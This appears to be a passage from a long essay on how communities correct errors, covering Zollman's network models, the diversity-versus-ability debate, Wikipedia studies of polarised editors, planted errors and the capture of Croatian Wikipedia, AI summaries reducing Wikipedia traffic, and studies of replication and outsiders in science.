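In Zollman's example, four researchers put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two below 0.5 use the old treatment, and the other two try the new one. The new treatment is better, but both trials go slightly against it. Each produces a result that has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. After all four researchers see both results, their beliefs fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Everyone is now below 0.5, so nobody tries the new treatment again, and the group gets no further evidence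 that could correct the mistake.

Such bad luck is fairly common, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. But if the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her belief would have stayed at about 0.56, and she would have run another trial, which might have corrected the error.

Zollman then simulated larger groups with three patterns of contact. In a cycle, the researchers form a ring and see only their two neighbours' results. A wheel adds a hub, one person who exchanges results with everyone. In a complete network, everyone sees everything. In 10,000 runs for each group size, the cycle settled on the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was the fastest and the cycle the slowest. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, density (the share of possible links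 that exist) predicted failure better than any other common measure. After disappointing results from the new treatment, about four times as many people changed their minds in a dense network as in a sparse one.

A chatbot that gives everyone the same summary of the same findings moves a community towards the complete network. In the model, the optimistic researcher is useful because she keeps producing evidence that the others have stopped producing. This implies that quoting a dissenter isn't enough, because if an AI answer mentions her view and nobody runs another trial, the community is no closer to finding its error.

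In Zollman's model, the only mistake a community can get stuck in is abandoning a new treatment that is better than the old one. If the old treatment is better, the group always finds out eventually, so persisting with the new one takes time but never leads to the wrong conclusion. Real communities can also get stuck on a bad new idea.

### Only when the problem is hard

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) re-ran the model with a much wider range of settings and found that the advantage of sparse networks usually disappears. In the original simulations, the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. When ten researchers each ran 1,000 trials a round, raising the new treatment's rate to 51 per cent cut the cycle network's advantage to less than 2 percentage points, and raising it to 52.5 per cent eliminated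 the advantage.

Larger groups also need less protection from bad luck, because they collect more data. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the complete network reached the right answer 99.12 per cent of the time and the cycle 100 per cent. But the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as many as the complete network's 20, and few communities would wait that long to gain less than one percentage point.

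The effect is real when learning is hard, which in the model means few researchers, small batches of data and two options that are nearly equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw it reverse in this model. They point out that it would be odd to advise researchers to share less data precisely when data are scarce. They prefer other remedies, such as having researchers keep exploring an unpromising theory, or requiring stronger evidence before anyone accepts or drops a theory. They also doubt that anyone knows which real communities resemble which settings of the model.

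Experiments with people have given mixed results on whether less contact helps groups solve complex problems. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reviews several. Mason and Watts found that groups with shorter paths between members earned more even on complex problems, contrary to earlier simulations. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer found that occasional contact can work better than constant contact because it gives people time to explore on their own. But Rosenstock and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches.

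The kind of task probably explains some of the conflict. In the simulated teams of *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026), close ties helped agents coordinate their actions, but in negotiations could make them settle on a poor compromise before exploring better ones.

### Disagreement that ends

Zollman's cycle mainly gives a community time to test rival views. Philosophers of science use "transient diversity" for disagreement that lasts long enough for this testing and then gives way to agreement. Rosenstock and colleagues found that communities needed transient diversity in all the models they discussed, so this need is better supported than the advice to communicate less. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* nevertheless leaves open whether transient diversity is decisive for efficient inquiry.

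Stubbornness can help in the same way as sparse contact. In a later version of the model, Zollman gave researchers more extreme starting beliefs, so that a few bad results no longer changed their minds, and this also kept rival treatments in use for longer. But when researchers were both stubborn and poorly connected, they disagreed indefinitely, which was a worse outcome than either condition produced alone.

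Other modellers have produced transient diversity with mild confirmation bias, moderate distrust between two groups, and companies that read everyone's research but don't share their own. Even prejudice can produce it. If a dominant group ignores a marginalised group's findings, the dominant group learns more slowly and keeps testing options it would otherwise have dropped. The marginalised group sees all the results, including those from the extra tests, so it reaches the truth more often, and the dominant group may never catch up.

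Philosophers of science have compared these mechanisms as possible policies, and most look like poor choices. Prejudice is unjust whatever its side effects, and nobody knows how to keep confirmation bias mild. Restricting communication slows work on easy problems for no benefit, and too much of any of these mechanisms splits a community into permanent camps. Testing inferior options also does direct harm. In medicine, for example, patients receive the worse treatment. An industry may also pay to prolong a disagreement long after the evidence has settled it.

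Three proposals are better. Funding bodies can put most of their money into the most promising theories and reserve some for less promising ones, perhaps choosing among credible applications by lottery. Communities can promote the work of researchers they have tended to overlook. Governments can require companies to share their research, possibly after a delay so that companies still have a reason to do the research.

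Temporary isolation can also be useful. Four teams working on the Event Horizon Telescope's picture of a black hole developed their images separately and compared them only at the end. No team could pick up another's mistake, so their agreement was stronger evidence that the picture was accurate. This isolation served a different purpose from Zollman's cycle, because the teams weren't defending rival theories.

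The funding proposal is the easiest to apply to AI. A system could present the best-supported account of inflation first and regularly give a little space to other accounts that still deserve testing. It would also need a rule for replacing those other accounts once they have failed enough tests.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Zollman's researchers already know about both treatments, but often a community has never thought of the better option, and its experts may all be searching in the same places. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, offer a theorem about this situation, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability".

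The theorem concerns a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, of which exactly one is the best. A problem solver is a rule that starts from any solution and moves to one at least as good, where it stops. Running the same rule again from that point changes nothing. Hong and Page add three assumptions:

- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver can improve on it.
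- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

Solvers are drawn at random from this pool, with repeats allowed. According to the theorem, with probability 1, there are two numbers, N₁ and a larger N, such that N₁ solvers drawn at random do better as a group than the N₁ best out of N drawn.

The proof has two parts. First, a large enough random group contains every kind of solver, so someone can always improve on any solution short of the best, and the group eventually reaches the best one. Second, if N is very large, the N₁ best solvers are all copies of the single top solver, which sometimes gets stuck, and its copies get stuck in the same place.

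Hong and Page also ran simulations with 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A solver is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12. The solver (1, 4, 11), for example, checks the point one step ahead, then four steps, then eleven, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three helps. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one stopped, and they take turns until none of them can find a higher value. Over 50 trials, groups of ten random solvers averaged 94.53 and groups of the ten best averaged 92.56.

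In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson shows that the theorem is false as stated, because two solutions might have equal value and a solver could move between them without improving anything. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but Thompson considers the repaired version trivial. If the pool has six solvers, fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty out of 10,000 draws will almost certainly be fifty copies of the top one. All six together would be expected to beat one of them. The comparison also doesn't match real hiring, since an employer can't hire the same applicant fifty times.

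Thompson credits the random groups' success in the simulations to their randomness. When Thompson chose groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, those groups did worse than the median random group.

*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports two replies to the first objection. Page showed that the problem of ties is easy to work around, and Kuehn argued that the remaining criticisms do little harm to the way political theorists use the result. The paper's own answer to the point about randomness is convincing. Hong and Page's measure compares lists position by position, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though both solvers check the same distances. Grim and colleagues instead built groups whose members covered as many different distances as possible. These groups significantly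 outperformed random ones, so the advantage comes from covering more of the possible approaches.

They also replicated the main result. On 1,000 random landscapes, nine random solvers beat the nine best 97.6 per cent of the time. But they object to calling the best solvers experts. When the values around the circle are completely random, doing well on one landscape gives a solver no particular advantage on the next, so the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. Real expertise should carry over to new cases, so an expert on car fuel efficiency should be able to judge next year's models too.

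To represent this kind of skill, Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring points similar values, so that good methods carried over from one landscape to another. When the landscapes were more than modestly smooth, groups of the best performers did better than random groups, but only narrowly (0.760 against 0.756 in one comparison). Random groups did better again when solvers could choose from a wider range of distances. If this carries over to real fields, outsiders will add most where there are many possible methods and the experts all use the same few.

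The simulations also included only competent solvers. In the run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best solver scored 87.3 on its own and the worst 84.3, so even a careless selection could not have included a very weak one. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* re-examined the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

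The simulations also assume that solvers recognise a better solution immediately, an assumption that matters even more for finding errors. Solvers only have to compare two numbers, so they always adopt a good suggestion, and a bad one does no harm. *When Agents Disagree* notes that the theorem depends on an effective way of combining the members' work but leaves open what makes it effective.

Groups of language models often lack an outside view. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) analysed 5,700 cases of models working in groups. When no member started with the right answer, groups with more varied starting answers improved more, and human groups showed the same pattern. But when just one member started with the right answer, the group often lost it, a process loss the paper puts at 46 to 51 per cent. A lone correct answer is therefore much more useful if it comes with evidence the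 others can check. It would help if the online-shop group published its price data along with its 5 per cent figure.

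## What does Wikipedia show about diversity and error correction?

Formal models leave out much of what happens when real people disagree. Wikipedia is a good place to study these disagreements because volunteers write its articles, almost anyone can edit them, and the site keeps every version. Most articles also have a "talk page" where editors argue about the text, so researchers can see who took part in a dispute and what happened to the article afterwards.

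### Do political opponents write better articles?

*The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) examines whether articles are better when liberals and conservatives write them together. The study covers about 21,000 English-language articles on American politics, 162,000 on social issues such as homelessness, and 50,000 on science.

Few editors state their politics, so the researchers inferred it from where people wrote. Wikipedia's own categories place some articles under American liberalism and others under American conservatism. If an editor has added K bytes of text to these articles, X of them to the conservative ones, the estimated leaning is

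p = (X + a) / (K + a + b)

where a and b represent the starting assumption that the editor picks articles at random. The researchers then stretched the scale so that −1 is the most liberal score and +1 the most conservative. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a and b are both 1,000. Someone who writes 3,000 bytes, all in conservative articles, gets p = 4,000/5,000 = 0.8, which is 0.6 on the stretched scale. Someone who corrects 20 bytes of spelling in the same articles ends up at 0.01, because so little text says almost nothing about a person's politics.

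One weakness of the score is that a liberal who spends a lot of time arguing on conservative pages will look like a conservative. To check the score, the researchers surveyed editors. The first survey produced 28 usable American replies, and the correlation between the score and the party people named was 0.35. Seven of the 28 had answered "Other", and the researchers assigned them to a side based on their comments. Without those seven, the correlation was 0.31 and no longer statistically significant. The 2017 preprint relied on this survey alone. The published version added a second survey, in which 41 American editors placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, and the correlation was weaker still, at 0.25. Still, given one Democrat and one Republican, the score correctly identifies which is which about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

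The researchers measured quality with an algorithm that Wikimedia's research staff had trained on articles that editors had already graded. It sorts articles into six grades, from "stub" to "featured article", and is within one grade of the editors' verdict about 91 per cent of the time. Misha Teplitskiy, one of the researchers, told Nautilus that the criteria include being readable, comprehensive and well sourced. An article can have all three qualities and still contain mistakes, so the study measures good encyclopedia writing and provides only indirect evidence about error correction.

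### How large is a factor of 19?

In all three areas, articles with more polarised editors, meaning those whose political scores had a higher variance, tended to have higher grades, even after the researchers controlled for length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. The magazine Reasons to be Cheerful gives the published odds ratios as almost 19 for politics and about 2 for both social issues and science. The preprint has nearly the same figures, though its table and text differ slightly (18.88 and 18.57 for politics, 1.79 and 1.90 for science).

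A factor of 19 sounds enormous, but it applies to one full unit of variance. If everyone on a team has the same score, the variance is 0. To reach 1, half the team must be at −1 and the other half at +1. Across 205,744 pages, the highest value was 0.822 and the average was 0.074, which is what you get when half a team is at −0.27 and half at +0.27. (Among individual editors, rather than within teams, the variance was about 0.04.)

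A more realistic change is one standard deviation, or 0.048, which would move the two halves of the average team out to about −0.35 and +0.35. For a political article, this multiplies the odds of a higher grade by 18.88 to the power of 0.048, or about 1.15. An even chance of reaching some grade would become about 53.5 per cent. For social issues and science, the same change raises the odds by only 3 or 4 per cent. The standard deviation comes from all three areas together, so the figure for politics is approximate, but any plausible correction would leave it far below 19.

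It is unclear whether polarisation causes even this much. Good articles on important subjects may attract both sides, or people who are willing to work with opponents may be better editors. Shi and colleagues accept that teams put together at random might show no benefit. They reply that Wikipedia has only one article on each topic, so anyone who wants to influence what the public reads about climate change has to deal with the editors already working on that article. This limits how far people can sort themselves into friendly groups, though tired editors can still leave.

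The science result needs extra caution because the researchers could estimate the politics of only 4.3 per cent of science editors and 1.5 per cent of social issues editors. When they repeated the analysis with only editors who worked on both politics and science, the results hardly changed.

### Arguing about less

The talk pages suggest why opposing editors might improve an article. Polarised teams argued at greater length but with less abuse. They also cited Wikipedia's policies more often, especially those requiring a neutral point of view and forbidding original research. In the preprint, the most polarised third of teams covered a 5.6 per cent narrower range of topics than the least polarised third and used a 23.4 per cent more varied vocabulary. One editor recalled that the two sides in a dispute over the meaning of "refugee" settled it with legal arguments that an impartial observer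 would accept.

Shi and colleagues also estimated how much of the link between polarisation and quality each of these habits explained. Narrower debate accounted for more than a third of it, and appeals to policy for only about 6 per cent. The small share for policy seems slightly at odds with Teplitskiy's comment, in the University of Chicago's *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*, that more oversight and bureaucracy can greatly benefit content. But a count of policy citations probably understates the policies' effect, since people who know a rule often follow it without anyone quoting it. The statistical model also fits the data poorly by the usual standards, so I wouldn't rely on the exact shares.

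Balance among editors seems to matter a lot. Some of the surveyed editors described trying alone to correct articles that a like-minded group maintained, and these disputes were more bitter and often ended in bans. A lone dissenter on Wikipedia may therefore do no better than the single language model that starts with the right answer and then gives it up in a group discussion.

Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu had earlier found that as more editors interacted on Wikipedia's coverage of American politics, individual biases weakened and the content became more neutral. Shi and colleagues similarly report that the average political score of an article's editors approaches zero as their number grows. Taken alone, this pattern is weak evidence, because the average of a large group will usually be close to the average of the population it comes from, even if its members don't influence each other.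 This objection doesn't apply to Greenstein and Zhu's result, which concerns the text itself. But neutral text can still be wrong, because an article halfway between the two American parties will contain any mistake they share.

### Planted errors

A more direct way to test error correction is to plant errors and see whether editors fix them. In 2004 Alexander Halavais, a communications scholar, inserted 13 errors into various articles under a false name. Some were believable, such as a claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse for four years. Editors removed all 13 within three hours. But he used the same false name for all of them, so anyone who caught one could look up the others.

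In late 2007, the philosopher P. D. Magnus tried a version that was harder to trace, inserting 36 false statements about philosophers. His *Fibs in the Wikipedia* lists them all and how long each lasted. Within 48 hours, editors had removed 15 and marked three more as doubtful or in need of a source, which left 18 untouched. The claim that a wild dog had mauled the young Kierkegaard lasted two minutes. The claims that Gilbert Ryle had a small farm where he tinkered with machines to look after livestock, and that Kant wrote much-admired poetry, survived the full two days. Two editors each removed three fibs in a row, so even here the 15 removals weren't all independent.

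The Scholarly Kitchen (2008) gives a median response time of two hours and 15 minutes. Editors made 16 of their 18 catches within nine hours, but in the remaining 39 hours they caught only two of the 20 fibs still unchallenged. Wikipedia's volunteer patrols watch a list of recent changes, so a false statement gets most of its scrutiny soon after it appears. If they miss it, it may be found only by chance. An editor queried Magnus's fib about David Hume after about 52 hours, but only after coming to the article to clean up vandalism.

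Magnus (2023), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, repeated the test and found "surprisingly similar results". According to Scientific American's *Wikipedia at 25*, more than a third of the false claims were removed within 48 hours both times. The community had changed a good deal between the tests, so the site's habits of checking seem to outlast the people who do the checking. However, the samples are small, and two days is short compared with how long an error can last. One hoax article, about an American composer named Jacob Isaacson, lasted more than 17 years before an editor nominated it for deletion in 2026.

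Some errors never appear on the list of recent changes. When a journal retracts a scientific paper, a Wikipedia article that cites it becomes unreliable even though nobody has edited the article. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) examined how quickly editors correct such citations. According to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, the median time was 228 days in the physical sciences, about five years in the health sciences and more than seven years in the life sciences. In these cases the outside information is already public and often undisputed, but it doesn't reach the people who could use it. An automatic alert would probably help more than a wider range of editors.

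### How a small group captured an encyclopedia

Opponents can correct each other only if both sides can edit. On Croatian Wikipedia, from about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators decided who could edit. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how the group introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and reverted, blocked or banned editors who objected.

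Wikipedia's language editions differed sharply on Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatia's fascist Ustasha regime ran during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave the much lower death tolls of known deniers equal weight with the estimates of academic historians. This is false balance, the presentation of two views as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. The deniers' figures were an outside perspective relative to the historical literature, yet the same administrators who shut out dissenting editors allowed them in. We evidently can't infer much about a community's openness to one kind of outsider from its openness to another.

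Kharazian and colleagues asked why this happened on the Croatian Wikipedia and not on its sister editions. Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian are closely related national variants of one language, and each has its own Wikipedia. A fourth edition, in "Serbo-Croatian", serves speakers of all three.

| Edition | Active editors per month | Reader devices per month | Captured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 181 | 4 million | Yes |
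| Serbian | 318 | 4 million | No |
| Bosnian | 44 | 1 million | No |
| Serbo-Croatian | 40 | 2 million | No |

A shortage of editors can't be the whole explanation, because the two smallest communities were not captured. Interviewees thought those two were hardly worth capturing. The Bosnian edition had few readers, and the Serbo-Croatian edition, which one editor called a place for outcasts, had no national audience to appeal to.

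The Serbian edition was as attractive a target as the Croatian one, but its founders had shared power early. One of them recalled that anyone who stayed and edited for a month became an administrator, and after two months a "bureaucrat", who can appoint other administrators. On Croatian Wikipedia, the founding editors gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and for a time one member of the next generation was practically the only active bureaucrat. Another member of that generation filled posts with friends, two of whom had access to the technical data used to identify people who secretly run several accounts. One of these two later fabricated such data. The group agreed its positions in private chats, then presented them to everyone else as settled. Kharazian and colleagues also cite a preference for personal, informal organisation over formal rules as a cause.

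This account is plausible, but it rests on 15 interviews, and important evidence of the good sense of Serbian Wikipedia's founders comes from one of the founders. Giving power to anyone who stays a month is also risky, because nationalists would have gained control of the site if they had been the first to join in large numbers.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, partly blamed the decision to have separate national editions. That fits Shi and colleagues' point about opponents having to share a single article, because Croatian and Serbian nationalists could each go to a Wikipedia of their own. Volunteer editors were largely responsible for the eventual correction, and by 2020 many of the administrators had lost their positions. Regional journalists and Croatian historians had also criticised the site publicly. The correction took most of a decade, even though the evidence about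 Jasenovac had been available throughout.

### Which outside views get in?

Wikipedia's rules about sources, which should have prevented the Jasenovac article, also determine which outside perspectives any article may contain. Stanford's *Inauthentic Editing* summarises the main rules. Verifiability means every statement needs a citation to a reliable source, and a ban on original research stops editors from adding their own findings. Neutrality means an article should present all the significant views in reliable sources, fairly and proportionately. Editors call this proportion "due weight", and it depends on a view's prominence in reliable sources, not on how many editors or members of the public hold it.

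These rules still let Wikipedia cover many fringe and minority views. English Wikipedia has an article on the flat Earth that describes the idea as archaic and disproven. The fiscal theory of the price level, which traces inflation to public debt, has appeared in ordinary economics journals, so an article on inflation can cover it, though more briefly than the standard explanations.

The research group that measures inflation from online shops has a harder time getting its figure into Wikipedia. If a journal or a major newspaper reports its figure of 5 per cent, editors can add it. If the group only posts the figure on its own website, someone will probably remove it, even if it is right and the official 3 per cent is wrong. Editors are mostly amateurs who can't check a price survey, so the rules have them rely on publishers to have done it. As a result, Wikipedia can seldom correct an error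 before its sources do.

Due weight also doesn't account for whether sources are independent. If twenty articles repeat the official figure and one independent survey contradicts it, the official figure gets more prominence. Due weight is a sensible defence against cranks, but a poor way to find an error that most of the sources share. Other systems use different tests. Community Notes on X, for example, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

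Wikipedia's requirement for published sources most disadvantages people whose knowledge nobody has published. A village may have a detailed oral history of its droughts, but an editor can't cite a conversation with an elder. An anthropologist has to publish the history first, and the article then cites the anthropologist. The same is true of craft skills, and of much of what people know in places with few newspapers or academic presses. This knowledge is often missing from AI training data too, and a chatbot can't get it from Wikipedia.

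Editors could relax the rules to accept sources such as recorded interviews. This would admit the elder's testimony, but it would also admit a recording of anyone's theory about Jasenovac. To make this work, editors would need another way to check testimony, such as comparing recordings from several people who had not heard each other's accounts.

### Fewer visitors

All of this depends on people coming to Wikipedia to read and edit, and AI may be keeping some of them away. In May 2024 Google began showing all its American users AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the search results. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates the effect on Wikipedia by comparing traffic to English articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages. In the latest version of the paper, visits from search engines to English articles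 fell by 5.45 per cent relative to the German ones and by 4.82 per cent relative to the French, a loss of roughly 100 million visits a month.

The February version put the loss at about 15 per cent, a figure that still circulates. That version used different comparison languages (Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese) and counted page views regardless of where visitors came from. It also measured changes in absolute numbers of views.

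The averages in the February version show why. Daily views per English article fell by 242, from 1,458 to 1,216, while articles in other languages lost only about 21 each. The method attributes the difference, about 220 views or 15 per cent of the English starting level, to AI Overviews. But the other articles started with only about 153 views a day, so their views fell by 13.5 per cent, not far from the 16.6 per cent fall in English. Measured proportionally, English did only about 3.5 per cent worse than the rest. The latest version compares proportional changes, and it covers about half a million articles in each comparison instead of 52,000.

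So 5 per cent is the better estimate, though it isn't very firm. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan applied the new method to Japanese, they found a loss of 16.53 per cent. They treat this only as evidence of the effect's direction, because the Japanese edition has a very different audience and the comparison covers a shorter period. The German and French results also depend on the assumption that the editions would otherwise have kept moving roughly in parallel. The results hold for departures from this assumption of up to 35 or 40 per cent of the largest change before the launch, but a larger departure could account for the whole effect.

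The estimate also averages over many searches that showed no AI summary and many readers outside the United States, so the effect is probably larger where a summary did appear. It leaves out the further articles that visitors would have clicked on. Scientific American cites a broader count from the Wikimedia Foundation, in which human page views were about 8 per cent lower over certain months of 2025 than in 2024. That decline could have many causes, including people asking a chatbot instead of searching.

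Nobody has shown that the lost visits have slowed corrections. Patrols of committed volunteers caught Magnus's fibs, and those volunteers presumably don't arrive through Google. The greater risk is probably that errors only a passing reader would recognise will go uncorrected. Ian Ramjohn, an ecologist from Trinidad and Tobago, began editing in 2004 after finding that Wikipedia's information about the country's government was ten years out of date, and fixed the page within minutes. Someone who reads the same outdated information in an AI summary has no edit button. Magnus argues in his blog post *It took me years to write it* (2023) that people came to accept Wikipedia partly because its community changed its practices to meet their worries, and that a chatbot has no such community.

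AI companies do give Wikipedia something in return. Since 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation has sold heavy users a faster, more dependable feed of its content through Wikimedia Enterprise. The text is free to reuse, so customers are paying for delivery. The income helps run the site, but it doesn't replace readers who know when a page is out of date.

Scientific American reports that Wikipedia editors are struggling to keep up with a growing volume of AI-generated text. In August 2025 English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators delete an article without the usual discussion if a language model clearly wrote it and nobody reviewed the result. Signs include invented references and remarks addressed to the chatbot's user. Each language edition makes its own rules, and small editions have few people to enforce them, which is a particular problem where much of the text is machine translation.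 Such rules keep out mistakes and also help preserve Wikipedia's independence from language models. Models are trained on Wikipedia, so if a model also wrote an article, agreement between the model and the article is very little evidence that either is right.

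## What do scientific communities show about outsiders and error correction?

Many of Wikipedia's sources are scientific papers, so its accuracy depends partly on how well scientists correct each other. Seven papers that report the same result might come from seven laboratories with no contact with each other, or from one laboratory and its collaborators. In one area of biomedicine, researchers have been able to check which kind of agreement is more reliable.

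### Seven laboratories or one

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, tested claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a human gene. They took the claims from a database where curators record findings from journals, and compared them with data from LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots exposed cells to thousands of compounds and measured how the genes responded. The two sources overlapped on 51,292 claims from 3,363 papers. A claim counted as replicated if the LINCS data showed the gene's activity changing in the claimed direction, so a random guess would be right about half the time.

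The main analysis uses only the 41 per cent of effects that were consistent across cell types, doses and durations. In the full set, 89 per cent of claims rested on a single paper. Such claims replicated about 60 per cent of the time, 19 per cent better than chance. Claims with about seven supporting papers replicated 45.5 per cent better than chance.

Danchev and colleagues took 2,493 claims that were each supported by several papers and measured how evenly the work on each claim was spread across authors. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every author wrote the same number of papers on the claim and rises if a few authors wrote most of them. The odds of replication for claims from the most centralised communities were 0.36 times the odds for claims from the least centralised. If a claim had an 80 per cent chance of replicating in the least centralised community (odds of 4 to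 1), it would have a 59 per cent chance in the most centralised (odds of 1.44 to 1), which is about the same as for a claim from a single paper. In a separate model in the study, a widely supported claim that only a centralised community had studied also did about as well as a single-paper claim. With a decentralised community, its predicted chance of replication was about 45 per cent higher.

This is what the arithmetic of shared errors predicts. The study also hints at how errors come to light. Two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9 per cent of the time when they had an author in common and 88.9 per cent of the time when they did not, so separate teams contradicted each other about ten times as often. Teams that shared authors also tended to share methods and cite the same earlier work.

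The comparison is observational, though. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied between experiments and for the prominence of the journals, but nobody can adjust for results that scientists never published. A team that tests someone else's claim and finds nothing may well not publish the result, so the claims that several separate teams confirm in print may have been strong from the start. The data offer some evidence of this selection, because the first papers on claims that later gained strong support already replicated 72 per cent of the time.

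A reader or an AI system deciding which claims to trust can treat independent confirmation as a good sign, whatever the reason it works. But a funding body that wants to make science more reliable by breaking up long collaborations needs evidence that independence is the cause, which these data can't provide.

A result can also replicate and still be false. The robots used methods typical of the field, so if a standard technique misleads everyone, it will have misled the robots too. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, a mathematical study of how research communities settle on theories, proves that repeated confirmation does not guarantee that a community converges on the truth. Separate author lists don't guarantee separate interests either, since one company can fund several teams.

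### What keeps outsiders away

Separate teams can check a field's claims only if they are willing to enter the field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines how this willingness changes when a leading scientist dies. The title comes from the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die.

The researchers identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. They used PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, to find the subfields in which each had been active. PubMed's software groups papers by their words and keywords, so the boundaries don't depend on who cites or works with whom. The researchers compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost an eminent scientist with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientist was still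 alive. The two groups had followed similar trends before the deaths, so the deaths probably caused any difference afterwards.

After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Most of the increase came from people who had done little or no work there before. Non-collaborators published about 38 per cent more papers that ended up in the most cited 1 per cent, but no more rarely cited papers. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on literature from outside it.

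The stars probably weren't blocking rivals' grants and papers. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on a grant panel of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, and only three edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist, because the effect was larger where the star had been more eminent. The collaborators left behind may also have discouraged outsiders. Subfields whose members worked together closely attracted fewer newcomers, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

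None of this shows that the stars were wrong. Citations measure attention, and Azoulay and colleagues caution that the newcomers' results need not contradict what the field already believed. A further test suggested that the new papers mostly added to earlier work without displacing it. The newcomers also didn't publish more in total. They moved from other subjects, which presumably lost something as a result. The researchers also note that gatekeeping may be useful when a field is young and needs shared assumptions to build on.

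The study does establish that outsiders can be missing from a field for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas. Better search can help AI systems find neglected papers, but it can't make up for papers that people decided not to write.

### Asking strangers

A company can get around this reluctance by inviting anyone to solve its technical problems. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 problems that 26 firms had failed to solve in their own laboratories and then posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solutions. Up to 80,000 people could see the problems, 993 sent in solutions, and the firms accepted solutions to 49 of the problems, or 29.5 per cent.

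This is a better test of correctness than counting citations, because each firm had said in advance what a solution must achieve. For 58 per cent of the problems, the solver also had to show that the idea worked in practice. In one case, a firm's toxicologists and outside specialists couldn't explain an abnormality found in their research. A protein crystallographer, who would not normally see a toxicology problem, explained it with methods routine in crystallography.

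The evidence that outsiders do better in general is weaker than this story suggests. Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the people who had submitted solutions and got 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). Each extra point raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent, but the result was no longer significant even at the 10 per cent level when the researchers left out answers from teams.

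They also classed women as outsiders to the scientific establishment and estimated that being a woman raised the chance of winning by 23.4 per cent. The difference is less striking across all entrants, where nine of the 113 women who submitted solutions won (8.0 per cent), compared with 50 of the 880 men (5.7 per cent). At the men's rate, six or seven women would have won instead of nine.

People also chose which problems to attempt. The crystallographer presumably recognised something familiar in the toxicology problem, and thousands of others read a problem and didn't attempt it. So the result doesn't imply that a firm should assign its chemistry problems to randomly chosen physicists. In addition, 72.5 per cent of winners said their solution drew at least partly on one that they or someone else had already developed.

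Only 75 of the roughly 1,640 submissions to the 166 problems won a prize. Some losing entries may have been workable, since most solved problems had a single winner, but 117 problems received no submission that was good enough. The firms could tolerate this failure rate because they knew what they needed and could test each entry against it. A field judging criticism of its own assumptions rarely has such clear criteria, and reading twenty bad criticisms to find one good one takes time its members could spend on research.

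### Expeditions from distant fields

In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) looked for successful outsiders across almost 20 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. Both also worked on the study of politically polarised Wikipedia editors.

Researchers built a statistical model that learns from past papers which keywords are likely to appear together next year, and which journals are likely to be cited together. The model gives a combination a high probability if its parts belong to the same area of research and are already popular. A paper is surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability. Surprising papers were more likely to be highly cited. Among the biomedical papers with the most unexpected keywords and journals, nearly half were in the most cited 10 per cent for their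 year.

Shi and Evans then asked who wrote such papers. Scientists with unusually varied careers were somewhat more likely to write them, and so were teams of people from different fields. But the best predictor was what Shi and Evans call an expedition, in which researchers publish in a journal far from the ones they normally write for. The most distant expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be a hit.

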